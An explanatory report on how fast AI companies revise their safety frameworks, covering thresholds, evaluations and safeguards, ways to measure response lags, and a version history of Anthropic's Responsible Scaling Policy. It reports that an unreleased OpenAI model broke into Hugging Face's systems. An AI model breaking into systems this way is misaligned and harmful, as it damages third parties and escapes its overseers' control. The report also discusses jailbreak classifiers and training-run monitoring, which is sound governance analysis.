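# How quickly AI labs revise their safety frameworks as capabilities advance

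## What a lab safety framework is and which of its parts can change

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will deal with the most severe risks from its most capable models. The company lists the dangerous abilities it watches for, explains how it looks for them, and describes the protections it will put in place once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its the Frontier Safety Framework.

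A safety framework covers only some of the harms AI could cause. Anthropic, for example, limits its framework to catastrophic risks and covers lesser harms in a separate usage policy. The three dangers that companies' frameworks cover most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. This list comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities.

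### Origins and spread

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on September 19 of that year. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind on May 17, 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later.

In its most recent count, from December 2025, METR listed twelve companies with safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The count is slightly broad, because only nine of them define levels of dangerous ability that call for new protections (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA don't), and only eight describe conditions under which they would stop developing a model. All twelve say how they will update their frameworks.

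Labs have revised their frameworks since METR's count, which used Anthropic's version 2.2. By November 2026, METR's *Published company policies* listed version 3.4, Anthropic's fifth version of the year. Google DeepMind went from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI kept its 2025 Preparedness Framework as the foundation but added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. In it, OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. A headline about "OpenAI's framework" could therefore concern either document. California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so the frameworks are no longer purely voluntary for those companies.

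### If a model can do this, then the company must do that

Most frameworks center on a conditional promise to strengthen safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a described level of dangerous ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, sets one such threshold for models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic technical background.

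The threshold doesn't define "significantly help" with a number, so Anthropic needs an evaluation suite, a set of tests that show how near a model is to the threshold. For biology, these have included trials that measure how much a model helps novices, tests of whether the model can automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and question sets about laboratory work. Each test is a proxy for the ability that concerns Anthropic, and a model can do well on the tests without being able to guide an amateur through a real weapons project. A model that does have that ability can also do poorly on the tests if the testers fail to draw out everything it can do.

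A determination is the company's dated judgment, based on evaluation results, that a model has reached the threshold, has not reached it, or may have. To treat a model as safe enough for ordinary protections, the company needs a rule-out, which is an argument from evidence that the model is below the threshold. If that argument fails, the company may treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold, without having shown that it did.

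Both situations came up in 2026. In February Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automated AI research then in its policy. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". On August 7 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the highest level of cyberattack ability in its framework. On September 1, 25 days later and after more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet that level. This meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

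The "then" consists of safeguards, the measures that reduce the risk from a capability. For its weapons threshold Anthropic lists:

- classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers;
- access controls, so that vetted users such as researchers can get exemptions from the classifiers;
- a continuing search for jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer anyway), through internal attack exercises and rewards for outsiders who find one;
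- security controls, including protection of the model's weights, the file of numbers that a thief would need in order to run the model without any of the above.

The threshold a model reaches determines when its safeguards must be ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. At "High", the company must sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys the model. At "Critical", it must also do so during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The extra requirement makes particular sense for hacking, because a model that can break into well-protected systems is a hazard to its own lab's network and everyone else's during testing.

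Outsiders learn about this mainly from two sorts of document. A company publishes a system card with a new model, reporting the tests it ran on the model and the safeguards it applied. Anthropic also created the Risk Report, which its policy has required since February 2026. It comes out every three to six months, whether or not there is a new model, and covers every model the company offers to the public, plus any unreleased ones that it judges to pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes changes to the policy since the previous report, including changes to two thresholds.

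### Four changes that look like one in the news

On August 18, 2026, Axios ran a story headlined *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The story covered the break-in, the determination about Astra, a pause in training, stronger monitoring and a coming rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had changed its practices but not yet its rules, though a reader could easily think the rules had changed that week. It had only announced the rewrite, and it had made the determination about Astra under the existing text.

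It helps to keep four kinds of change apart: a text revision, a reworded threshold, a replaced evaluation, and a new or stronger safeguard.

A text revision is a new published version of the framework, and it may change nothing that directly affects a model. For example, Anthropic's version 3.2, from April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. It also required regular briefings for the trust. These changes may matter a good deal for accountability, but they left every threshold, test and safeguard the same.

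Version 3.3, four weeks later, did reword a threshold, the one for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it did this to track the danger it had in mind more closely, and it listed no new test or safeguard in its change log. Rewording a threshold can change whether a model counts as having crossed it, even if the model and the evidence stay the same. Thresholds are part of the text, so changing one requires a revision, but many revisions leave the thresholds alone. The number of versions is therefore a poor guide to how often a company has changed its thresholds.

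A lab can change its evaluations without revising its framework. This was less clear at first. Anthropic's first policy specified placeholder tests for whether a model could act autonomously, and in 2024 the company replaced them with tests that it considered stronger. It later conceded that, on one reading of the policy, it should have revised the text when it made the change. Version 2.0, in October 2024, resolved the problem by removing prespecified tests from the policy. The company instead had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold, using the best tests available at the time. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance.

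OpenAI's framework also contains no details of the capability tests, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text. Anyone who follows only the frameworks will miss most changes to the tests, because the evidence of them is in the system cards. xAI and Magic rely much more on numerical benchmarks in their frameworks, so for them a new test probably does require revising the framework.

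Finally, a lab can strengthen its safeguards without changing its framework document. The best example is the set of measures OpenAI took in August under a framework text from April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and kept its largest planned run of that type on hold. It required stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. It also extended automated monitoring to training runs and tests that the earlier system had not covered, which used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored.

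Anthropic finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological weapons classifiers on October 6, 2026, almost three months ahead of the target, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Six weeks later, METR's index still listed version 3.4, from July, as Anthropic's latest policy.

### Why speed matters, and why it isn't the same as safety

The speed of revision matters because a model gains abilities when a company trains it, whether or not the company's policies are ready. OpenAI had already observed in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its tests would have to keep up. Until a dangerous ability has matching safeguards, anyone with access to the model can use it. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that a lack of safeguards can cause harm even when nobody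 outside the company has access.

A company can close that gap by responding faster or by holding back the capability. The second option was fairly theoretical until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI paused training. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "now everything is happening faster" and argued for slowing down enough to get through the dangerous stretch safely, while rejecting a full stop as neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic had by then paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It didn't need a new rule to do this, because its policy had stated explicitly since April that the company could pause whenever it saw fit, even when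 not required to.

A quick revision may loosen a framework. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill and access to steal a model. The company argued that the danger in question came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That argument is reasonable and may be right, but the change still left the company promising less than before.

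The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic had described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In the 2026 version, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Even if that argument is right, the change weakened Anthropic's commitment.

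Other revisions are harder to score. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion by other means, such as limiting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse. Whether the change made anyone less safe depends on how well those other rules work, which can't be judged from the date of the revision.

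Testing more often can also backfire. Anthropic's first policy called for a full round of evaluations every three months, and the company found that this deadline pushed its teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests. It once finished a round three days late and thought the extra time improved the results. The next version of the policy allowed six months between rounds.

The opposite pattern, in which safeguards improve but the text doesn't change, is better for safety in the short run. However, outsiders can hold a company to what it has written down much more easily than to a practice it adopted in a hurry and could quietly drop. Anthropic's partial remedy is that once a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy departures from it.

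OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards for a Critical model during development, but commentary at the time noted that it did not yet specify the responses at that level. OpenAI had to work them out in the summer of 2026, when such a model was already in training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, describes a framework to codify its new practices as still in progress, almost four weeks after the company declared Astra Critical.

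## How to measure the delay between a capability and the response

Measuring how quickly a company responds to a dangerous capability requires a date for the capability and a date for the response, and both are hard to establish. For OpenAI's Astra, the delay could be measured from August 7, 2026, when the company could not rule out the capability. The delay is zero if that finding counts as the response, 25 days if the firm determination does, and more than seven weeks if the rewritten framework does. The starting date is also uncertain, because the first signs of the capability may well have appeared before August 7.

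### Four dates and three lags

For any capability, four dates matter:

- C, when the first evidence appears that the capability exists;
- D, when the company determines that a model has reached the matching threshold, or may have;
- S, when the matching safeguards are in force;
- R, when a text revision that addresses the capability takes effect.

Three lags follow from them:

- detection lag = D − C
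- safeguard lag = S − C
- text lag = R − C

Suppose a company's testers first see a model do something dangerous on March 1. The company concludes on March 31 that the model has a dangerous capability, switches on new classifiers on April 30, and puts a revised framework into effect on August 28. Measured from March 1, the detection lag is 30 days, the safeguard lag is 60 and the text lag is 180. The safeguard lag consists of the 30 days the company took to recognize the problem and the 30 it then took to switch on the classifiers. Separating these periods is useful because better tests shorten only the first, while safeguards built in advance shorten only the second.

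A company's finding that a model has not reached the threshold doesn't count as D, because the company hasn't yet recognized the capability. When a company first says a model "may have" reached the threshold and later says it "has", as OpenAI did with Astra, both dates are worth recording. The earlier one is usually the better D, because the company has reason to start acting then.

A negative safeguard lag is the best case and means protections were running before any model had the capability. A negative text lag means the company described the danger in advance, which is the main purpose of a framework. Detection lag should almost never be negative, because companies base their determinations on evidence. It can be zero if the first evidence is the company's failure to rule the capability out.

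The text lag also depends on which part of the text is measured. OpenAI's April 2025 framework already contained a Critical threshold for cyberattacks about sixteen months before Astra, so the lag for the threshold is about minus sixteen months. The framework left open the responses at that level, and the lag for those was 52 days on September 28 and still growing. Reporting either number alone would be misleading.

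### Problems with the dates

C is the weakest of the four dates. A company's own staff usually see the first evidence, in test results or in daily work, and the company chooses what to publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for instance, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders have to use the first public evidence, which often comes later than the first evidence and can't come before it. Safeguard lags calculated from it are therefore minimums, if the safeguard date is right.

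System cards make this bias worse. Suppose testers notice an ability in January, and in April the company publishes a system card that describes the ability, the determination and the new safeguards. The public record shows a lag of zero, but the real safeguard lag could be three months.

The first evidence of a capability can also come from outside the company, before any incident. A July 22, 2026 newsletter on Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page discusses whether the Hugging Face break-in should have been foreseen. Barry, who leads capability tracking at Epoch, a research group that measures AI progress, said that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had led the group to expect that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack. If he is right, measuring the delay from the break-in understates it.

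A model's release date is always public, but it can be a poor substitute for C because companies can use a model internally before they release it. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of its September release, one of its two main questions was whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research while the company was developing the model. Such a capability takes effect inside the company, perhaps months before any customer sees the model. Internal and external safeguards should also get separate dates, because a company may protect the public version of a model on the day of release but have much weaker controls on its own staff's copy until then.

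METR had ten business days of access to test the capabilities of Opus 5.5, and it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. An outside evaluation like this can provide evidence for C, but it can't establish D, which is the company's own decision.

Some cases have no end date yet, so only the minimum lag is known. Statisticians call these censored observations. OpenAI's missing text on Critical responses was one on September 28. Leaving such cases out of an average makes companies look faster than they are, because slow responses are the most likely to be unfinished.

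A threshold that no model has met is censored in a different way, because the delay has no start date. If a company published a threshold in April 2025 and no model had reached it by April 2026, the threshold is at least twelve months ahead of the capability, and the lead is still growing. Companies that follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI will always have such cases because, as METR notes in its comparison of frameworks, the code requires them to define at least one risk tier that their model has not reached. Statistical methods can combine finished and unfinished cases, but with only a handful per company, it is probably more honest to list each one.

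Text lag is the time between a model first showing a capability and the framework addressing it, which can differ from the interval between two versions of the framework. Suppose a company's models show a new ability in June, and the company revises its framework the following January and February. The interval between the revisions is one month, but the text lag is seven months if the January revision addressed the ability, or eight if only the February one did. A company can also leave its text unchanged for two years without any lag, if no new capability appeared in that time or the old text already covered it.

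### Coding what a revision does

Counting versions reveals very little, so researchers need to judge each change by its effect. They can do this by applying the old text and the new text to the same model and evidence, then comparing what the company has to do under each.

- Tighter: the company must do more in at least one realistic situation (test sooner, protect better, stop earlier) and less in none.
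- Looser: it may do less in at least one realistic situation, and must do more in none.
- Clarifying: the wording differs, but the company's duties come out the same.
- Procedural: the change concerns who decides, reviews or reports, and leaves the thresholds, tests and safeguards alone.

Each code applies to a single change, because one version often contains several changes that need different codes. In Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, turning some of the company's own commitments into recommendations for the industry is coded "looser", and introducing the Risk Report is coded "procedural". A change that makes a duty stricter for some models and weaker for others should get both "tighter" and "looser", with a note of which code applies to which models.

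A change that a company calls a clarification is not coded as one if someone can name a plausible model that would have exceeded the threshold under the old wording but not under the new wording.

The code also does not reflect whether a change was wise, so readers can debate the merits without also disputing what happened. Anthropic's move from three to six months between rounds of testing is coded "looser", even though the company had a decent argument for it. OpenAI's removal of persuasion is also "looser" because the framework now requires less, whatever its other rules achieve.

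For the text lag, R should be the first revision that changes a threshold, a required test or a required safeguard for the capability. Clarifications don't qualify, and procedural changes rarely do.

METR's comparison of twelve frameworks is the closest thing to a cross-company measurement of these texts. It records whether each framework contains each of nine elements. By December 2025, nine of the companies had said when or how often they would run evaluations. Only seven had said they would try to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, which matters for measuring delay because weak testing postpones the first evidence of a capability. METR didn't date the capabilities or time any response, so its table contains no lags. It also compared only written intentions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the companies kept to them.

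METR first published the comparison in August 2024. Differences between its editions would show roughly when a company added an element, but not precisely enough to measure responses that take weeks. Measuring the lags requires dating the capability and the response in each individual case.

### From days to capability growth

Even a correctly dated lag in days can mislead, because models don't improve at a constant rate. If a company took 60 days to respond in both 2023 and 2026, models may have improved much more during the second delay. Adjusting for this requires a measure of capability that covers several years of models, and two such measures are widely used.

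The first is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and takes an average of the times of those who succeed. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person t hours, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

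p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The number is about the difficulty of the work and not about how long the model runs, since models usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It isn't a guarantee either. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

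The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). For misuse, a low success rate may be the relevant one, because an attacker who can retry easily doesn't need a model that works half the time. But METR (2026) points out that the curve has only two parameters, so the 20% and 80% horizons aren't fully independent of the 50% one.

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, on which the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days (4.3 months), compared with 165 days on the old set.

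METR published its next big update in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added evidence on abilities that matter for AI research. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The summary puts the earlier plot's pace at one doubling every four months, close to the 131-day figure.

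A measure that doubles every τ months grows by a factor of 2^(T/τ) over T months. Over a 12-month review cycle, a seven-month doubling time gives 2^(12/7), or about 3.3-fold growth. A four-month doubling time gives 2^3, or 8-fold growth, and a 131-day doubling time gives about 6.9-fold growth.

| Time between reviews | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
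| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.6-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 6.9-fold | 8-fold |

A company that considered an annual review adequate when horizons doubled every seven months was accepting 3.3-fold growth between reviews. With horizons doubling every 131 days, it would have to review its framework about every 7.4 months to keep growth between reviews at that level. By the same formula, the 25 days between OpenAI's failed rule-out and its firm determination on Astra correspond to growth of about 14% at that pace.

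### How far to trust the time horizon

The growth rate of the time horizon is much more reliable than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If that also holds for the 131-day figure, the time horizon grows between about 5.8-fold and 8.6-fold in a year.

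The horizons themselves moved much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the current pace. This matters for dating C, because if somebody defines a dangerous capability as a horizon of a certain number of hours, the date on which models crossed that line could be off by five months either way. That is longer than many of the lags one would want to measure.

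The problem is worst for the newest models. By March 2026, METR's tasks were close to saturation, the point at which models score so high that a test no longer separates them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or well over a year of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally but still concluded that her forecasts from that January were much too conservative.

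Long tasks are expensive to test on people. When METR updated its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set.

Increasing the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Comparisons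 between review cycles are most reliable among recent models, whose horizons are well above 30 minutes.

A more basic objection is that the tasks are too clean. METR designs most of them so that a program can check the answer, and reinforcement learning works best on such problems. The November update included tasks that need judgment, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers found none of the evaluations models designed for them useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

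Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap must come from comparing different kinds of work, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did, so the growth rates may differ too.

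The time horizon is more useful for some capability thresholds than for others. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so growth on checkable tasks is probably a fair guide to growth in cyberattack ability. Automated AI research involves choosing what to work on, so the same figure could overstate how much that ability changed during a delay. The time horizon has little direct bearing on biological weapons, since almost none of the tasks involve biology.

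Outside measurements also take time. METR usually needs one to two weeks or more for one evaluation, it skips some models, and its results may appear well after a release. As of May, its list had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The time horizon is therefore a backup to the company's own tests for establishing the date of first evidence.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index is based on item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A model can therefore get a score without taking every test, and Epoch can add harder benchmarks as models saturate the old ones. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June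 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Before then, it had risen by 6 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 later in September 2026, almost exactly on the newer trend line.

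Other measures also show the speed-up. In an April report, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggested that this was because recent training hasn't focused on such conditions, but it also had only about a year of earlier data for that test, too little to be confident of detecting a change.

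The index rises linearly, so the doubling formula doesn't apply, and the growth during a delay is the yearly rate multiplied by the delay in years. At the current rate of 14 points a year, the index rises 14 points during a 12-month review cycle and 3.5 points during a 3-month cycle. Before reasoning models, it rose 6 points a year, so by this measure, the growth between reviews has more than doubled for a company that has kept to an annual review throughout. Fourteen points is about the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 164 in September 2026.

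The index measures short delays poorly. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which spans more than five months of progress, while the 25 days in the Astra case correspond to about one point. Existing scores also change as Epoch adds results, and on November 4 it switched to a new statistical model, so a delay is best measured using two scores from the same edition.

A general score can also hide the ability that matters. Astra led the overall index in September and set a record in mathematics, but it was three points behind Fable 5.1 on software engineering. For cyberattacks, Epoch AI's separate cyber index is a better choice because it includes security benchmarks that the general index leaves out. Epoch gives a model a score in a specific field only if the model gets between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field, since results near the floor or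 ceiling are poor measures of ability.

A third way to judge a delay, also using the cyber index, is to compare it with how long the company's model stays ahead of models that anyone can download. In October Epoch AI estimated this lead at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Once a downloadable model catches up, attackers can use it instead and avoid the company's safeguards. A company with a safeguard lag of seven months would therefore have left its model unprotected for the whole period when safeguards could have helped most.

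## Anthropic's policy, version by version

Anthropic's framework is the easiest to measure because it is the oldest and the company has logged each revision with its date and usually its reasons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions in less than three years. The last column of the table codes each revision as tighter, looser, clarifying or procedural, as defined earlier, and several revisions have more than one code.

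| Version | In force from | Days since the last | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | – | First policy, built on fixed safety levels | Baseline |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | 392 | Separate capability thresholds; less detailed rules for tests and safeguards | Tighter and looser |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | 167 | More thresholds; no duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Tighter and looser |
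| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | 44 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | 286 | Rewrite: Risk Reports, Frontier Safety Roadmap, recommendations for the industry | Looser and procedural |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | 37 | Automated-research threshold reworded; freedom to pause made explicit | Clarifying, arguably looser |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | 27 | Long-Term Benefit Trust gains powers over outside reviews | Procedural |
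| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | 27 | Threshold for novel weapons reworded | Tighter and looser |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | 43 | Automated-research threshold reworded again; new reporting rules | Procedural, arguably looser |

The codes for the reworded thresholds are debatable. In versions 3.1 and 3.4, Anthropic ruled out broader readings of its automated-research threshold. In 3.3, it raised the ability a model must have to count as a novel-weapons risk, but also began covering less destructive weapons.

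Version 3.4 was still the latest on December 5, 2026, 150 days after it took effect.

### Why shorter intervals don't mean faster safeguards

The four intervals between versions up to 3.0 averaged about 222 days, and the four since then averaged about 34. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon of the best models grows about 3.2-fold in 222 days and 1.2-fold in 34. The shorter intervals alone don't show that Anthropic now responds to new capabilities more than six times as fast.

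The contents of the revisions don't support that conclusion. None of the four versions since 3.0 added a required safeguard. Anthropic made its largest safeguard upgrade in May 2025, during the period of slow revision, when it introduced the protections against chemical and biological misuse that it calls ASL-3. It then kept improving those protections while the policy's text stayed the same for 286 days.

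Some of the recent revisions also corrected earlier ones. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified two passages that readers of version 3.0 had flagged as unclear. One was the automated-research threshold, which the company reworded again in version 3.4, acknowledging that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". A complete rewrite followed by corrections would produce short intervals between versions at any company, whatever its models could do.

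The pace has slowed again. It has been 150 days since the last revision, longer than the previous four intervals combined. Including this unfinished interval raises the average since version 3.0 to at least 57 days.

The longer intervals don't measure Anthropic's speed well either, because they leave out work that was under way before they began. Version 3.0 came 286 days after version 2.2, but Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year and wished it had come "a lot faster". Karnofsky led the drafting of version 3.0 at Anthropic and had helped METR develop the original idea of such policies in 2023. If he started pushing in early 2025, Anthropic published two small revisions while it was still discussing the large one. For a revision of that size, a year from proposal to publication is probably a better estimate of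 Anthropic's speed than either average.

### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: fewer fixed rules

The first policy sorted both models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the standard set of protections at the time, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for more dangerous models. In version 2.0, Anthropic kept the levels for safeguards only and introduced separate capability thresholds. It could then match safeguards to a specific capability without assigning the whole model to a level.

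Version 2.0 also downgraded one threshold to a checkpoint. Under version 1.0, a model would have needed stronger safeguards once it was capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning roughly that it could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Under version 2.0, Anthropic would test such a model further and speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but would no longer automatically have to apply them. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and had since concluded that the abilities it first had in mind didn't require ASL-3 safeguards.

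Anthropic also added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development. The revision therefore loosened the policy for models that could survive on their own but not do useful AI research, and tightened it for models that could do the research but not survive on their own.

Version 1.0 specified technical and operational measures for ASL-3. Version 2.0 set the standard that safeguards had to meet and let Anthropic choose the measures. Under the same date, Anthropic published detailed plans for those measures on its website and called the plans non-binding. In 2026 it did much the same on a larger scale, moving its plans for future safeguards to a page it could update without issuing a new version of the policy.

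The rules for testing became less exact too. Version 1.0 had specified that testers should use 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities and keep a sixfold buffer between tested models and dangerous ones. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict the buffer with any confidence. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. Version 2.0 replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates and allowed more time between rounds of testing. The sixfold requirement depended on a measurement that Anthropic didn't know how to make, so removing it after failing to meet it was more reasonable than it looks.

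Version 2.1 is harder to defend because it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic had models at the current one. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Version 2.1 did add a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programs, and it split the AI research threshold in two.

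That reasoning is plausible, but the timing was convenient. Anthropic activated ASL-3 less than two months later, when the tests for ASL-4 would probably have been due. Anthropic recorded in the policy's changelog that it had dropped the commitment, but the summary on its website called the updates minor and mentioned the new promise without the one it replaced. Version 2.2, which followed in May, excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard.

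### Version 3.0: arguments in place of levels

By early 2026 Anthropic had still not defined ASL-4 and higher levels in any detail, and in version 3.0 it stopped trying to. It kept the term ASL for protections already in place but decided that listing safeguards for future abilities was too rigid. Instead, for each threshold, it described the argument a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk.

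The policy now has a table that sets Anthropic's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry, and the two can differ considerably. If a model could replace scarce experts in designing a novel biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more types of use, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers on early detection. Its recommendation for the industry is stricter: even well-funded, well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to get past a company's safeguards reliably. Meeting that standard would probably require security close to Level 4 on a scale from the research organization RAND.

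In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund write that the Level 4 standard would protect model weights from theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic's previous policy had included that standard among its own future commitments. Williams and Freund also note that the new policy removed radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyber operations without explaining why.

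Anthropic's earlier promise to hold back dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards had always included a way out, and Williams and Freund trace how it widened:

- In 2023, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent.
- From version 2.0, it was enough that another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.
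- Since version 3.0, Anthropic has started from the weaker safeguards and will adopt the stronger ones if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

In three steps, an exception for emergencies became the default.

Anthropic offered more transparency in return. Williams and Freund particularly welcomed the Risk Reports because they cover models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why the company went ahead. They wrote that no other frontier company did this in a structured way. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that was clearly better and cost no more to implement, though it didn't promise to delay a model to do so.

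Williams and Freund saw the new system's main weakness as Anthropic assessing its own work. Version 3.0 required an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a model above the automated-research threshold and the public version left out so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge its conclusions.

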